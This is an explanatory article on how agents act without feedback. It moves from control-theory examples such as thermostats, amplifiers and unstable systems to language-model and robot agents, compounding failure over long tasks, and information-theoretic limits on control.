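# Acting without feedback: when an AI agent's unchecked actions can be relied on and when they cannot

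## What does it mean for an agent to act without feedback?

Broadly, an agent is anything that selects actions to bring about some state of the world, such as a heating controller, a person, a robot, or a language model with access to a computer. Feedback is information about the result of an action that reaches the agent and can change its later actions. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering such systems, classifies them by whether they use feedback. An agent works in closed loop when it chooses each action using observations that reflect the effects of its earlier actions, and in open loop when it follows a course fixed in advance that nothing observed along the way can change.

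A domestic boiler can run with or without feedback. On a timer, it burns from six to eight every morning, whatever the temperature of the house. On a thermostat, it burns until the room reaches 20 °C, stops, and starts again when the room has cooled by a degree. If someone leaves a window open overnight, the timed boiler still delivers two hours of heat, and the house stays cold. The thermostat keeps the boiler burning for longer. It doesn't need a sensor on the window because it responds to the drop in temperature.

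The heating system contains all the parts of a loop. Its goal is a room at 20 °C. Its policy is to burn gas below 19 °C and stop at 20 °C, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it knows or observes into actions. The action is burning gas, and the environment is the house with its radiators, walls and weather. The open window is a disturbance, which is a change in the environment that the agent neither caused nor predicted. The observation is the thermometer reading. If the wire between the thermometer and the boiler is cut, the loop is open, even if the thermometer still works.

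Let o_t be the observation at step t and a_t the action. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the settings in which language-model agents operate, writes the open-loop policy as π(a_t | o_0), so every action, however late, depends only on the initial observation. A closed-loop policy has the form π(a_t | o_0, a_0, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t). The boiler timer uses less information than either policy, since it does not use even o_0.

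*Historical Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on control, traces feedback to the water clocks of Ktesibios in Alexandria in the third century BC, where a float probably regulated the water level as in a modern toilet cistern. The first recorded use of the word "feedback" dates from 1920. According to the chapter, the major reason to use feedback, and some would argue the only one, is to compensate for disturbances and system behaviour that the designer does not know. If the designer of a house's heating knew all of these in advance, a well-set timer would work as well as a thermostat.

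Definitions of feedback vary between fields. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to another control textbook, defines it as an interaction in which two or more dynamical systems influence each other, which would include melting ice and a warming climate as well as a boiler. For agents, it is more useful to define feedback narrowly, as information about an action's result that reaches the part of the agent that chooses actions, because an agent and its surroundings can affect each other without that information getting there.

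### Looking, checking and revising

People say that an agent "acts blindly" when they mean quite different things.

An agent may act without first observing the state of the world. A software agent does this when it deletes a folder without listing its contents, and so does a person who flips a light switch in an unfamiliar dark room. The person finds out at once whether the light works, so an agent that doesn't look beforehand may still be able to check the result reliably afterwards.

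An agent may also leave an action unverified, meaning that it goes on without comparing the action's assumed effect with the actual state of the world. Stepper motors, which turn by a fixed angle for each electrical pulse, often work this way. The controller counts pulses and calculates the position from the count. If the load is too heavy, the motor skips steps, and the machine runs slightly out of adjustment until someone resets it. This can happen even if the controller started from an exactly measured position, because that measurement can't detect a step that fails later.

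An agent can also lack feedback when it observes the results of all its actions but cannot adjust what it does next. For example, a script might record an error message after each failed command and then run the next command regardless. A person can use the log later, but none of the script's later actions depend on it, so by the definition above the script has no feedback and runs in open loop.

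These cases need different remedies. Looking first helps the agent that deletes folders. A position sensor helps the motor only if the controller compares the sensor's reading with the count. More sensors would not help the script, which needs a branch in its code that stops or takes a different action when a command fails.

### Feedforward

Some heating systems have a sensor on the outside wall. When the air outdoors turns cold, the controller raises the heat before the rooms have cooled. This is feedforward, in which the agent measures a disturbance and compensates for it without measuring the result. It can act sooner than feedback, since a thermostat cannot respond until the room is too cold. *Historical Introduction* points out that feedforward, unlike feedback, also cannot destabilise a system. FBSwiki adds that feedback lets sensor noise affect the system's behaviour.

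An agent that acts without feedback depends heavily on its model, the stored means by which it predicts what its actions will do. The heating controller needs a figure for how much extra heat the house requires for each degree the outdoor temperature drops. If the owner insulates the loft, that figure becomes too high and the rooms overheat, but nothing in the system detects the mistake. The outdoor sensor can't detect an open window either.

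Feedforward therefore falls between the two definitions. Observations alter the agent's actions, so its course is not fixed in advance, but none of those observations reflects what its actions have done. Nothing corrects the agent's own mistakes, so in that respect feedforward belongs with open loop. (Some engineers use the word for open-loop control in general and call the outdoor sensor "disturbance feedforward", as *Historical Introduction* does.) Good designs often combine feedforward with feedback, so that feedforward provides most of the control action and feedback removes the remaining error.

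### Four AI systems

Whether a system counts as open or closed loop depends on the timescale. A thermostat that reads the room temperature once a minute runs open loop between readings. A timer that the householder resets every month is part of a one-month loop. So it is more informative to ask how long an agent acts between observations, and how much can change or go wrong in that time.

A language model that answers a single question without tools acts almost entirely without feedback. It receives no new information from outside between reading the prompt and finishing its answer. If it recommends five commands and the first would fail on the user's machine, it still writes the other four. In a conversation, it gets feedback only when the user writes back and reports what happened.

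A system that writes a whole plan before executing it goes longer without feedback, and more is at stake because the system itself acts. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* gives the example of HuggingGPT, in which a language model assigns parts of a request to specialised AI models. HuggingGPT determines the complete sequence of tasks from the initial request and takes in no feedback during execution. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) gives three reasons why a robot cannot rely on this approach: the language model may write a wrong plan, the robot's movements may fail even if the plan is right, and the surroundings may change. The usual solution is to replan, making a new plan from a fresh observation after carrying out part of the old one. Some robot planners replan only when an action fails, which reduces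 the amount of planning but leaves them vulnerable to failures that no sensor detects.

However, an agent that has a plan may look open-loop but run in closed loop. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a design in which a planner passes its plan to an executor, which picks actions one at a time based on the environment's responses. Nothing in the design makes the executor follow the plan.

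Tool-using agents observe the result of each step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model a prompt, and the model either writes a final message or requests a tool call, such as running a shell command. The program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls before the model returns control to the user. The loop is closed because each output can change the next action, but the only feedback is what the tool returns. If the agent edits a file without running a test, the output shows at most that the edit was made, which is not evidence that the program works. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cautions that such observations may also be partial, delayed or outdated.

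Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, locate the feedback loop entirely in the program surrounding the model, which they call the harness. On their account, the language model alone is open-loop because it receives only what the harness gives it and retains nothing between steps unless the harness supplies it again. They propose a measure called control lag, the number of steps between the detection of an anomaly and the arrival of a correction at the model. With a lag of five, the agent takes five steps based on wrong information about its situation. This measure helps show where feedback can get lost, but they also credit error recovery to the harness rather than the model, which seems too strong. If the model reads an error message and disregards it, nothing has been corrected, so closing the loop also requires a model that responds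 to the feedback the harness delivers.

The robot model *π0* (2024) turns camera images and a spoken or written task into arm movements. On most of its robots, it issues 50 commands a second but uses new camera images only every half second, after 25 commands. Engineers call this an action chunk, a short run of actions chosen together and carried out without new images in between. A more recent humanoid system, *ω-0* (2026), predicts 25 actions, carries out 8 and then takes a new image. A half-second gap matters little when the robot is reaching for a mug standing on a table, but it matters more when the object is moving. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a related robot model with conveyor belts, the faster of which moves a cube 5 cm per second, or 2.5 cm in half a second.

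The robot carries out 24 of every 25 commands without a new image, so nearly all its actions are open loop. It still responds to its surroundings far more closely than the chatbot does, because most household objects move little between images.

All of these systems also have an outer loop, a slower process in which people observe what an agent did and correct, retrain or stop it. The householder who resets the timer is part of one, as is the developer who retrains a chatbot after complaints. An outer loop can improve later actions, but it comes too late for the action that prompted the correction unless someone can undo it.

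### Why a model's own text is not feedback

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, but this process brings in no new information about the world. Let X be the prompt together with everything stored in the model, Y the text it writes, and W the state of the world that the text describes. The text depends on W only through X, so I(W; Y | X) = 0, which means that the text adds no information about W for anyone who already has X. Rereading the text can still help the model catch an arithmetic error or a contradiction, because it may not have worked out everything that X implies. But rereading can't supply information that is missing from X, such as whether a particular file exists.

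A model may treat its own output as new information. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how, using an example with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out what the expert knew. Whenever the expert opens box 1 in these records, the prize is there, so the model correctly learns that P(prize | box 1) = 1.

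Now the model has to choose for itself. It picks box 1 at random, takes the choice as evidence in the way that an expert's choice would be evidence, and predicts the prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain about box 2. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written do(box 1), which the agent imposed without knowing where the prize was:

P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

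The model can find out where the prize is only by opening the box. If it finds a frog in box 1, it can validly infer that the prize is in box 2, because that evidence came from outside the model. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects."

The error disappears when the model can observe what the expert observed, and training can reduce it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) measures the delusion as the divergence between the policy of someone who sees the hidden fact and the policy of a model that does not, D_KL(p(a|s) ‖ p(a)), which is exactly one bit for the two boxes. The same paper shows that a model can first learn the structure of a task from records and then lose the delusion with little fine-tuning on the correct distribution. This training corrects only the false confidence; the model still has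 an even chance of finding the frog.

### Feedback from an earlier time

An open-loop plan can be based on earlier feedback. The householder may have settled on two hours of heating after trying one hour and finding the house cold, even though the timer now runs without feedback. A language model's one-shot answer likewise draws on training in which errors changed the model, and on records of people who could see what they were doing. *Historical Introduction* points out that all controller design involves a model of the system, whether or not anyone writes it down, and that the quality of control depends on the quality of that model. An agent without fresh observations relies on earlier ones, which remain useful as long as the world stays close to how it was when they were gathered. Once the world drifts away from that state, errors build up at a rate that can be studied mathematically.

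In an empty house during a January frost, the timed boiler's two unchecked hours may keep the pipes from bursting, whereas an idle boiler would have let them freeze. In a July heatwave, the same two hours do more harm than leaving the boiler off, because they heat rooms that are already too hot. The timer, the policy and the lack of feedback are the same in both months, so the lack of feedback alone doesn't determine whether the action was worth taking. When does an unchecked action leave things better than no action?

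## Why do errors grow without feedback, and how does feedback reduce them?

The harm an unchecked action does depends partly on what happens to its error afterwards. If a heating timer overheats a house by 2 °C, the house loses heat faster than usual, so most of the error is gone by the next morning. A stepper motor that skips a step stays one step out for the rest of the job. A broom balanced on someone's palm falls faster the further it leans, so its error grows.

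One equation covers all three:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t).

Here x(t) is the error at step t, the distance between the actual state and the desired one. The agent's action is u(t), and b is how strongly that action affects the error. The last term, w(t), is noise, a random disturbance that differs at each step. The number a is the fraction of the current error that carries over to the next step if the agent does nothing. It is below 1 for the house, exactly 1 for the motor and above 1 for the broom. Control engineers call a system unstable if its errors grow when left alone, as the broom's do.

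### How fast errors accumulate

Suppose that the agent starts with no error, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and there is no feedback. A disturbance that arrived i steps ago now counts a^i times its original size. Because the disturbances are independent, their variances add up, and after T steps the variance of x is

1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(T−1)).

The square root of this sum is the standard deviation, or spread, of the error.

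| a | Spread after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 5.2 | 256 | about 30,000 |

At a = 0.9, old disturbances eventually fade as fast as new ones arrive, so the spread levels off and an agent can run without feedback indefinitely if it can tolerate an error of that size. At a = 1, disturbances don't fade, and the spread grows with the square root of time. At a = 1.1, the early disturbances account for most of the spread because they have had the longest to grow. The three systems still look fairly similar after ten steps, so a short trial would not reveal how differently they behave later.

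Planning the actions more carefully does not reduce the spread. If the agent fixes u(0), u(1), u(2) and so on in advance, those actions shift the average path of x, but the random deviation around that path follows the same equation without the u term. The spread after 50 steps is therefore still 256 for any plan. Knowing the starting point better also has limited value, because it does not reduce the noise that arrives later. It removes only the initial error, and an initial error of 0.01 grows to about 1.2 in 50 steps at a = 1.1 and shrinks to almost nothing at a = 0.9.

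Now let the agent observe x at every step and push against it, using the rule u(t) = −k·x(t). The equation becomes

x(t+1) = (a − bk)·x(t) + w(t),

so feedback has replaced a with a − bk, a number that the designer can choose. With b = 1, setting k to 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 turns the three systems into the same one, with a − bk = 0.5. Its variance is 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …, which adds up to 4/3, and its spread settles at about 1.15 within a few steps. For the unstable system, this replaces a spread of 256 with one of 1.15.

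The spread can't fall below 1, whatever k the agent chooses, because the newest disturbance always arrives after the latest action. Setting a − bk to zero brings the spread to exactly 1, but few designers would do this in practice because observations are noisy and delayed.

### Correcting a wrong model

The agent may also be wrong about b, the strength of its actions. Suppose it assumes b = 1 and uses k = 0.6 on the system with a = 1.1, but its actions are 20% weaker than it assumes. Then a − bk is 0.62 instead of 0.5, and the spread rises from 1.15 to 1.27. The loop stays stable for any true b between about 0.17 and 3.5. It fails if b has the wrong sign, because every correction then adds to the error.

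Control theory expresses this tolerance through the loop gain L, the size of the correction that an error of one unit produces by the time its effect has travelled once around the loop. Let r be the target, y the result, and P the strength with which actions affect the result. A controller that acts in proportion to the remaining error, with strength C, gives y = PC(r − y). Writing L for PC and solving for y,

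y = L/(1 + L) · r.

If P is wrong by a small percentage, y is wrong by that percentage divided by 1 + L. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) calls the factor 1/(1 + L) the sensitivity.

A heating system is meant to keep a house 10 °C warmer than the air outside, but its boiler is 10% weaker than the designer assumed. Without feedback, the house ends up 9 °C warmer, 1 °C short. Feedback reduces the shortfall, even though the designer's model is just as wrong. If each feedback controller is set so that a boiler of the assumed strength would give exactly 10 °C, a loop gain of 9 leaves the house 0.11 °C short, and a loop gain of 99 leaves it 0.01 °C short.

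Some controllers also add up the error over time and act on the running total. Åström points out that if such a loop is stable and settles, it can only settle at zero error, because any remaining error would keep changing the total and therefore the action. This works even when the designer knows b only roughly.

The method comes from telephone engineering. Long-distance lines needed many amplifiers in series, and small changes in each one's supply voltage added up to large changes over the whole line. *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (Black, 1934) describes a solution that Black developed at Bell. He built an amplifier with 40 decibels more gain than it needed, a hundredfold excess in voltage, and fed part of the output back to the input to cancel the excess. When the supply to the tubes rose from 240 to 260 volts, a conventional amplifier's gain changed by about 0.7 decibels, and the new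 one's by less than 0.01. This agrees with the formula's prediction of about a hundredfold reduction.

Black reports a field trial in Morristown, New Jersey, with seventy feedback amplifiers in series. If seventy conventional amplifiers had each drifted 0.7 decibels in the same direction, the total drift would have been 49 decibels, a factor of about 80,000 in power. At 0.01 decibels each, the total would be 0.7 decibels, or about 17%.

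His analysis also shows that feedback does not correct errors in the circuit that carries the output back to the input. Changes in the amplifying tubes hardly affect the result, but changes in this return circuit affect it almost in full. The engineer can therefore use cheap, variable tubes as long as the return circuit is accurate. Similarly, a thermostat whose thermometer reads two degrees too high will hold the room two degrees too cold however powerful the boiler is, and any agent that relies on faulty sensors can go wrong in the same way.

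### What feedback costs

Feedback can add more error through sensor noise than it removes. In the stable system with a = 0.9, the spread without feedback was 2.3. If the agent's sensor has noise with a standard deviation of 3 and the agent corrects the whole apparent error at each step, with k = 0.9, the spread rises to 2.9. With the gentler k = 0.4, it falls to 1.8. So the agent can still benefit from a poor sensor if it doesn't treat each reading as exact.

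Feedback also reduces the error from some disturbances while increasing the error from others, a trade-off engineers call the water-bed effect. In the same system, with k = 0.4 and an exact sensor, when the disturbance is a constant push of one unit per step, feedback cuts the error from 10 to 2. But when the push alternates between +1 and −1, feedback raises the error from 0.53 to 0.67, because each correction arrives after the push has reversed direction and so adds to it.

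A theorem of Hendrik Bode's quantifies how feedback that reduces error at some frequencies of disturbance amplifies it at others. It uses the logarithm of the factor by which feedback multiplies the error at each frequency. *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback* gives the version for systems that move in steps. In a stable system, the average of these logarithms over all frequencies is zero, so any reduction at some frequencies comes with an equal amplification at others. In an unstable system with one variable, the average is log₂|a|, where a is the factor by which the variable is multiplied at each step without feedback. This average is above zero, so amplification outweighs reduction. A designer can still gain a great deal by moving the amplification to frequencies at which disturbances are rare. For example, weather changes slowly, so a heating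 controller doesn't need to handle rapid fluctuations well.

Delay does more damage than noise. Consider the simplest correction, with no noise at all:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t).

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the error dies out for any k between 0 and 2. With k = 1.5 the agent overcorrects, and an initial error of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125. Now suppose that the observation is one step old:

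x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1).

With the same k = 1.5 and an error that has stood at 1 for two steps, the next values are −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75 and about 3.6, because the agent keeps correcting an error that it has already corrected. The limit on k comes from solutions of the form z^t, which must satisfy z² − z + k = 0. For k above ¼, the two values of z are complex numbers of magnitude √k, so the error oscillates and, once k exceeds 1, grows without bound. At k = 1, it repeats every six steps.

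One step of delay therefore halves the strongest correction the agent can safely make. The limit keeps falling as observations get older, to 0.62 when they are two steps old and 0.15 when they are ten. A person adjusting an unfamiliar shower has the same problem, because the water arriving now reflects where the tap was several seconds ago. Turning the tap a little and then waiting works because the error in the water temperature doesn't grow by itself in the meantime.

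Errors in an unstable system grow while the agent waits, so the agent cannot simply slow down. Åström gives the example of balancing a stick upright. A short stick falls faster than a long one, and a person's nervous system takes about 0.07 seconds to respond, so he calculates that a person can reliably balance only sticks longer than about half a metre. A camera system that takes 50 images a second has a delay of 0.02 seconds and could balance a stick of about 4 cm. Other designs fail because the system first moves the wrong way in response to a correction. Åström cites a motorcycle with rear-wheel steering, which the US Department of Transportation commissioned as a safe design but nobody could ride.

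Tests that check only how a system responds to commands can miss instability. *Feedback Fundamentals* describes a controller that cancels a system's instability in the equations but not in the real system. The system moves smoothly to a new target when the operator sets one, but if something disturbs it from outside, the error grows exponentially.

Early amplifiers had a similar problem, which engineers called singing. The circuit produced a tone of its own, as a microphone does when it is too close to a loudspeaker. Black at first suspected that an amplifier would sing whenever a signal returned around the loop in step with the original and at least as strong. His experiments suggested that the rule was more complicated, and his colleague Harry Nyquist then derived the correct criterion, which accounts for the loop's behaviour at every frequency.

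*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a robot learns from demonstrations, slight mistakes in its learned responses can create an unstable loop in which errors grow exponentially, even when the underlying system is stable. The paper also shows that carrying out longer chunks of actions between observations helps in such stable systems.

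### How much must an agent observe?

If an unstable system multiplies an agent's error by a factor of |a| at each step without feedback, then by the data-rate theorem the agent must receive more than log₂|a| bits of information about the state per step to keep the error bounded.

Suppose the agent knows that the error lies within some interval. After one step without observation, that interval is |a| times as wide. An observation of R bits can distinguish 2^R cases, so at best it divides the width by 2^R. The interval stops growing only if 2^R exceeds |a|, or equivalently, if R exceeds log₂|a|.

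For a = 1.1, the minimum is 0.14 bits per step, or roughly one yes-or-no answer every seven steps. An error grows by a factor of 1.95 over seven steps, and one yes-or-no answer can offset that growth by halving the uncertainty. Over eight steps the error grows by a factor of 2.14, which is more than one answer can offset.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, study a controller that receives one of a fixed number of messages at every step. They prove that the smallest number of messages sufficient to stabilize the system is the whole-number part of *a*, plus one. When *a* is at least 1 but less than 2, two messages are enough, and most of the time they can report only whether the error is positive or negative.

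When the noise never exceeds some size B, the controller can work from the sign of the error and a bound on its size, without measuring the exact size. If the error is at most C in either direction, the controller waits for the sign and then pushes the other way with strength aC/2. The next error is then at most (a/2)·C + B. With a = 1.5, B = 1 and a starting bound of 10, the bounds are 10, 8.5, 7.4 and so on, falling towards B/(1 − a/2), which is 4. As a approaches 2, this final bound grows without limit.

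This scheme fails if the noise is occasionally very large, because the controller would keep making corrections suited to a small error while the actual error grows. Kostina and colleagues therefore use some of the messages to check periodically whether the error is still within its assumed bound. If it isn't, the controller stops acting and tests wider and wider intervals until it finds one that contains the error. An agent that assumes its errors are small has to test that assumption from time to time, and in this design the test requires no extra messages per step.

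A bounded error can still be large. With a = 1.1 again and noise between −1 and 1, one yes-or-no answer per step can keep the error within about 2.2. One answer every seven steps also satisfies the theorem, but the guaranteed bound is then around 370. Martins and Dahleh prove more generally that, when disturbances are normally distributed, the first log₂|a| bits per step go towards preventing the system from running away, and only the surplus can reduce the effect of disturbances. They also caution that carrying the minimum number of bits on average may not be enough if the connection is unreliable. A run of lost or garbled messages gives the error time to grow, and in an unstable system a later run of good messages may not fully undo the harm.

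*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reviews earlier results showing that, with several variables, the required rate is the sum of log₂|λ| over the unstable directions, where λ is the factor by which errors grow in each direction. Directions in which errors fade add nothing to the sum, so an agent can ignore most of what happens around it if it observes the few things in which errors would grow.

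The classical theorem assumes that a sensor measures the state perfectly and that only the link to the controller limits the information it receives. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, instead study the limits imposed by the sensor, which may be noisy or distorted. They find that the same minimum applies to the information that the readings carry about the unstable part of the state. If the readings carry less than this, no later computation can make up for it. Their guarantee of success requires more than the minimum if the remaining uncertainty has an irregular shape rather than a normal distribution.

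These results apply to unstable systems. When |a| is below 1, the required rate is zero, which matches the table, where the spread at a = 0.9 levelled off without any observation. In a stable system like this, an agent needs feedback only to make the error smaller, and an entropy bound on control limits how much each bit can reduce it.

### Tasks made of discrete steps

Many of the steps a software agent takes, such as finding a file, editing it, running a program and sending the result, either work or don't, so there is no continuous error to measure. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, a task of H steps succeeds with probability p^H. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time.

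Now suppose the agent checks each step and repairs nine errors in ten. The effective failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and all 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time. A loop gain of 9 reduces a heating system's error by the same factor of ten.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) solves the formula for the number of steps H that an agent can complete at a given success rate s. The result is H = ln s / ln p, where p is the chance of success at each step. At a 50% success rate, an agent that is 99% reliable per step can complete 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% reliable can complete 693. On a benchmark of single steps, these two agents would score less than one percentage point apart. The derivation assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that the steps are independent, and that the agent never corrects itself.

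Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, the average success rate per step is a poor guide to how often whole tasks succeed. If one 100-step task in a hundred relies on a broken tool and fails at every step, while every other task goes perfectly, the average success rate per step is 99%, and 99% of whole tasks succeed. If every task instead contains exactly one impossible step out of its hundred, the average per step is still 99%, but no task succeeds. The formula's 37% lies between these extremes.

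The formula p^H fits some test results for language-model agents but is far off for others. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared success at different task lengths on controlled tasks with checkable answers, and the formula fit the results in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long chains of dependent requests to software services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed single segments 94.9% of the time, so the formula predicts that it would complete about 35% of chains of 20 segments, but it completed 72.7%.

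Part of that gap may come from the scoring. The benchmark grades a chain on its last segment and any earlier results that later segments depend on, so an early mistake that affects nothing later doesn't lower the score. The rest may be real competence. Differences in difficulty would also produce a gap in this direction. If half of all tasks have steps that never fail and half have steps that fail 2% of the time, the average is still 99% per step, but 57% of 100-step tasks succeed rather than 37%. However, the benchmark's prediction allows for differences between its simulated environments, so differences of that sort can't explain the whole gap. *APIFlow-Bench* proposes that longer chains fail more often mainly because they are more likely to include a segment the agent can't complete.

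Other evidence suggests that success falls faster than the formula predicts. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* also reports that the risk of failure rises as an agent gets further into a task. If the failure rate starts at 0.5% per step and climbs steadily to 1.5% by the hundredth, a developer who tested only the first few steps would expect 61% of 100-step tasks to succeed, but only 37% would. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, suggests that the cause is agents' limited ability to detect and undo early errors. That explanation seems incomplete, because an agent that makes errors at a constant rate and never recovers from them follows p^H exactly. For success to fall faster, something must make later steps harder, such as small unnoticed mistakes that the agent then builds on. Those mistakes would behave like errors in the one-variable system when a is above 1.

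How quickly agents fail also depends on the setting. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), agents that control a body can break down after only a few actions, while agents that browse the web may remain reliable over a similar number. One possible reason is that a web agent can often undo a mistake by pressing the back button, but a robot that drops a glass can't undo the break.

The 90% figure for an agent that checks its work also depends on this, because it assumes the agent can repair every error it catches. If half of the errors it catches are irreversible, such as sending an email to the wrong person, the effective failure rate is 0.55% per step. Only 58% of 100-step tasks then succeed, although the agent catches as many errors as before.

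## How much can an agent achieve without observing its surroundings?

Some television remotes have separate buttons for on and off. Others have a single power button, which turns the television off if it is on and on if it is off. Someone in the next room who wants the television off can rely on an off button without looking, but the power button may turn the television on if it was already off.

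How much an agent can achieve without observing therefore depends partly on which actions it can take. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd proved a theorem that separates what an agent can do through its actions alone from what it can do only by observing. The data-rate theorem concerns unstable systems over many steps, whereas this one covers a single action in almost any system. It uses two quantities from information theory.

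### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain something is. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

For n equally likely values, the entropy is log₂ n bits. A television that is equally likely to be on or off has 1 bit of entropy, and a random string of five binary digits, which has 32 possible values, has 5 bits. If the television is on nine evenings in ten, its entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because a guess of "on" is usually right. If it is always on, its entropy is zero.

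Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let H(X|A) be the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows A. Then

I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A).

Suppose the television is equally likely to be on or off, and a person listening through the wall judges correctly nine times in ten. Knowing the person's judgement reduces the uncertainty about the television from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between the judgement and the television's state is 0.53 bits. Mutual information is zero only when the two quantities are independent.

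### The theorem and its proof

Let X be the state of the environment before the agent acts, A the action, and Y the state afterwards. A policy is open-loop if I(X;A) = 0, meaning that the action is independent of the state. Touchette and Lloyd call every other policy closed-loop. Because the agent acts only once, it has no earlier effects to observe, so their definition of closed-loop includes an agent that observes the state once and then acts, as a feedforward controller does. The theorem applies to observation in general, including feedback.

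The entropy that the policy removes is ΔH = H(X) − H(Y). Let ΔH_open be the most that any open-loop policy could remove, starting from any distribution of states. Then

ΔH ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;A).

The proof relies on an idea that Touchette and Lloyd (2001), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, develop at length: a closed-loop controller is equivalent to a collection of open-loop controllers, each of which handles some of the cases. Take only the occasions on which the agent chooses one particular action a. On those occasions it does exactly what an open-loop agent that always chose a would do, so it can't remove more entropy than ΔH_open. The rest is algebra:

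1. For each action a, H(X|A=a) − H(Y|A=a) ≤ ΔH_open.
2. Averaging over the actions gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ ΔH_open.
3. Knowing the action can't increase uncertainty on average, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A), and therefore H(X|A) − H(Y) ≤ ΔH_open.
4. Adding I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A) to both sides gives H(X) − H(Y) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;A).

The open-loop term depends on how the available actions change the possible states. A single power button switches on to off and off to on, so pressing it leaves the uncertainty unchanged. An off button sends both states to off, so it can remove a full bit without any observation. Other actions, such as throwing a pack of cards in the air, add entropy by turning one state into many possible ones. Touchette and Lloyd also prove that an open-loop agent never reduces entropy further by choosing its action at random, because that randomness can only add to the uncertainty of the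 result.

### One observed bit, one bit of control

Touchette and Lloyd use the power button as an example and describe it as a logic gate. Let X be the initial state and Y the final state, with 0 for off and 1 for on, and let A be 1 if the person presses the button and 0 otherwise. Then Y = X XOR A, which is 1 if exactly one of X and A is 1.

If both starting states are equally likely, they remain equally likely after any open-loop policy, so ΔH_open is zero. A person who looks first can press the button only when the television is on, which leaves it off every time. The observation provides one bit of information and the policy removes one bit of entropy, the most the theorem allows.

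The two sides remain equal for the person listening through the wall. The television ends up in the wrong state one time in ten, so its final entropy is 0.47 bits. The policy therefore removes 0.53 bits, the same amount of information that the person's judgement provided.

If the television is initially off on nine evenings in ten, its entropy is only 0.47 bits, and a person who can't observe it should not press the button. Tossing a coin to decide whether to press it would raise the entropy to one bit.

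### When observing gains much less

In most tasks, an agent converts information into control less efficiently. In one guessing game, a computer secretly picks a random string of five binary digits, and the player then enters a string. The computer outputs 00000 if the two match, and otherwise outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

A player who sees nothing should always enter the same string, and any string except 00000 will do. If the player enters 11111, the output is 00000 with probability 2/32, never 11111, and each of the other 30 strings with probability 1/32. The entropy of the output is

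(30/32) × 5 + (2/32) × 4 = 4.94 bits,

barely below the original 5. A player who sees the first digit can copy it and enter 1s for the rest. This doubles the chance of a match to 1 in 16, but the entropy falls only to 4.85 bits.

| Digits seen | Entropy of the output | Entropy removed | Theorem's limit on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
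| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The theorem gives an upper bound, and a policy can fall far below it. Seeing the first digit reduces the entropy by less than a tenth of a bit, while seeing the fifth reduces it by 2.83 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total reduction but not the gain from each further digit. In a task like this one, an agent may gain almost nothing from observation until it has observed nearly everything.

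Players can also waste what they see. If a player sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each, that action carries five bits of information about the computer's string. But the guess never matches, the output is always the original string, and the player does slightly worse than one who sees nothing.

### Why the starting distribution matters

A player who sees nothing removes only 0.06 bits, but the limits in the table start at 1 bit because ΔH_open refers to the most favourable starting distribution. If the computer picked only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, a player who always entered 11111 would get 00000 every time and remove a full bit without looking.

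The inequality can fail if both agents are compared from the same start. For example, suppose a machine has one working state and 31 faulty ones. In each state, exactly one action leaves the machine working, and if it already works, that action is to do nothing. Any other action leaves it in a random faulty state. A mechanic knows that the machine has one of four equally likely faults, so the starting entropy is 2 bits.

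A mechanic who doesn't diagnose the fault has to pick one of the four repairs, which works one time in four. The attempt raises the entropy by 2.53 bits, to 4.53 bits. A mechanic who identifies the fault gains 2 bits of information, repairs the machine every time, and removes 2 bits of entropy. Observing 2 bits therefore leaves the entropy 4.53 bits lower than acting blindly from the same start.

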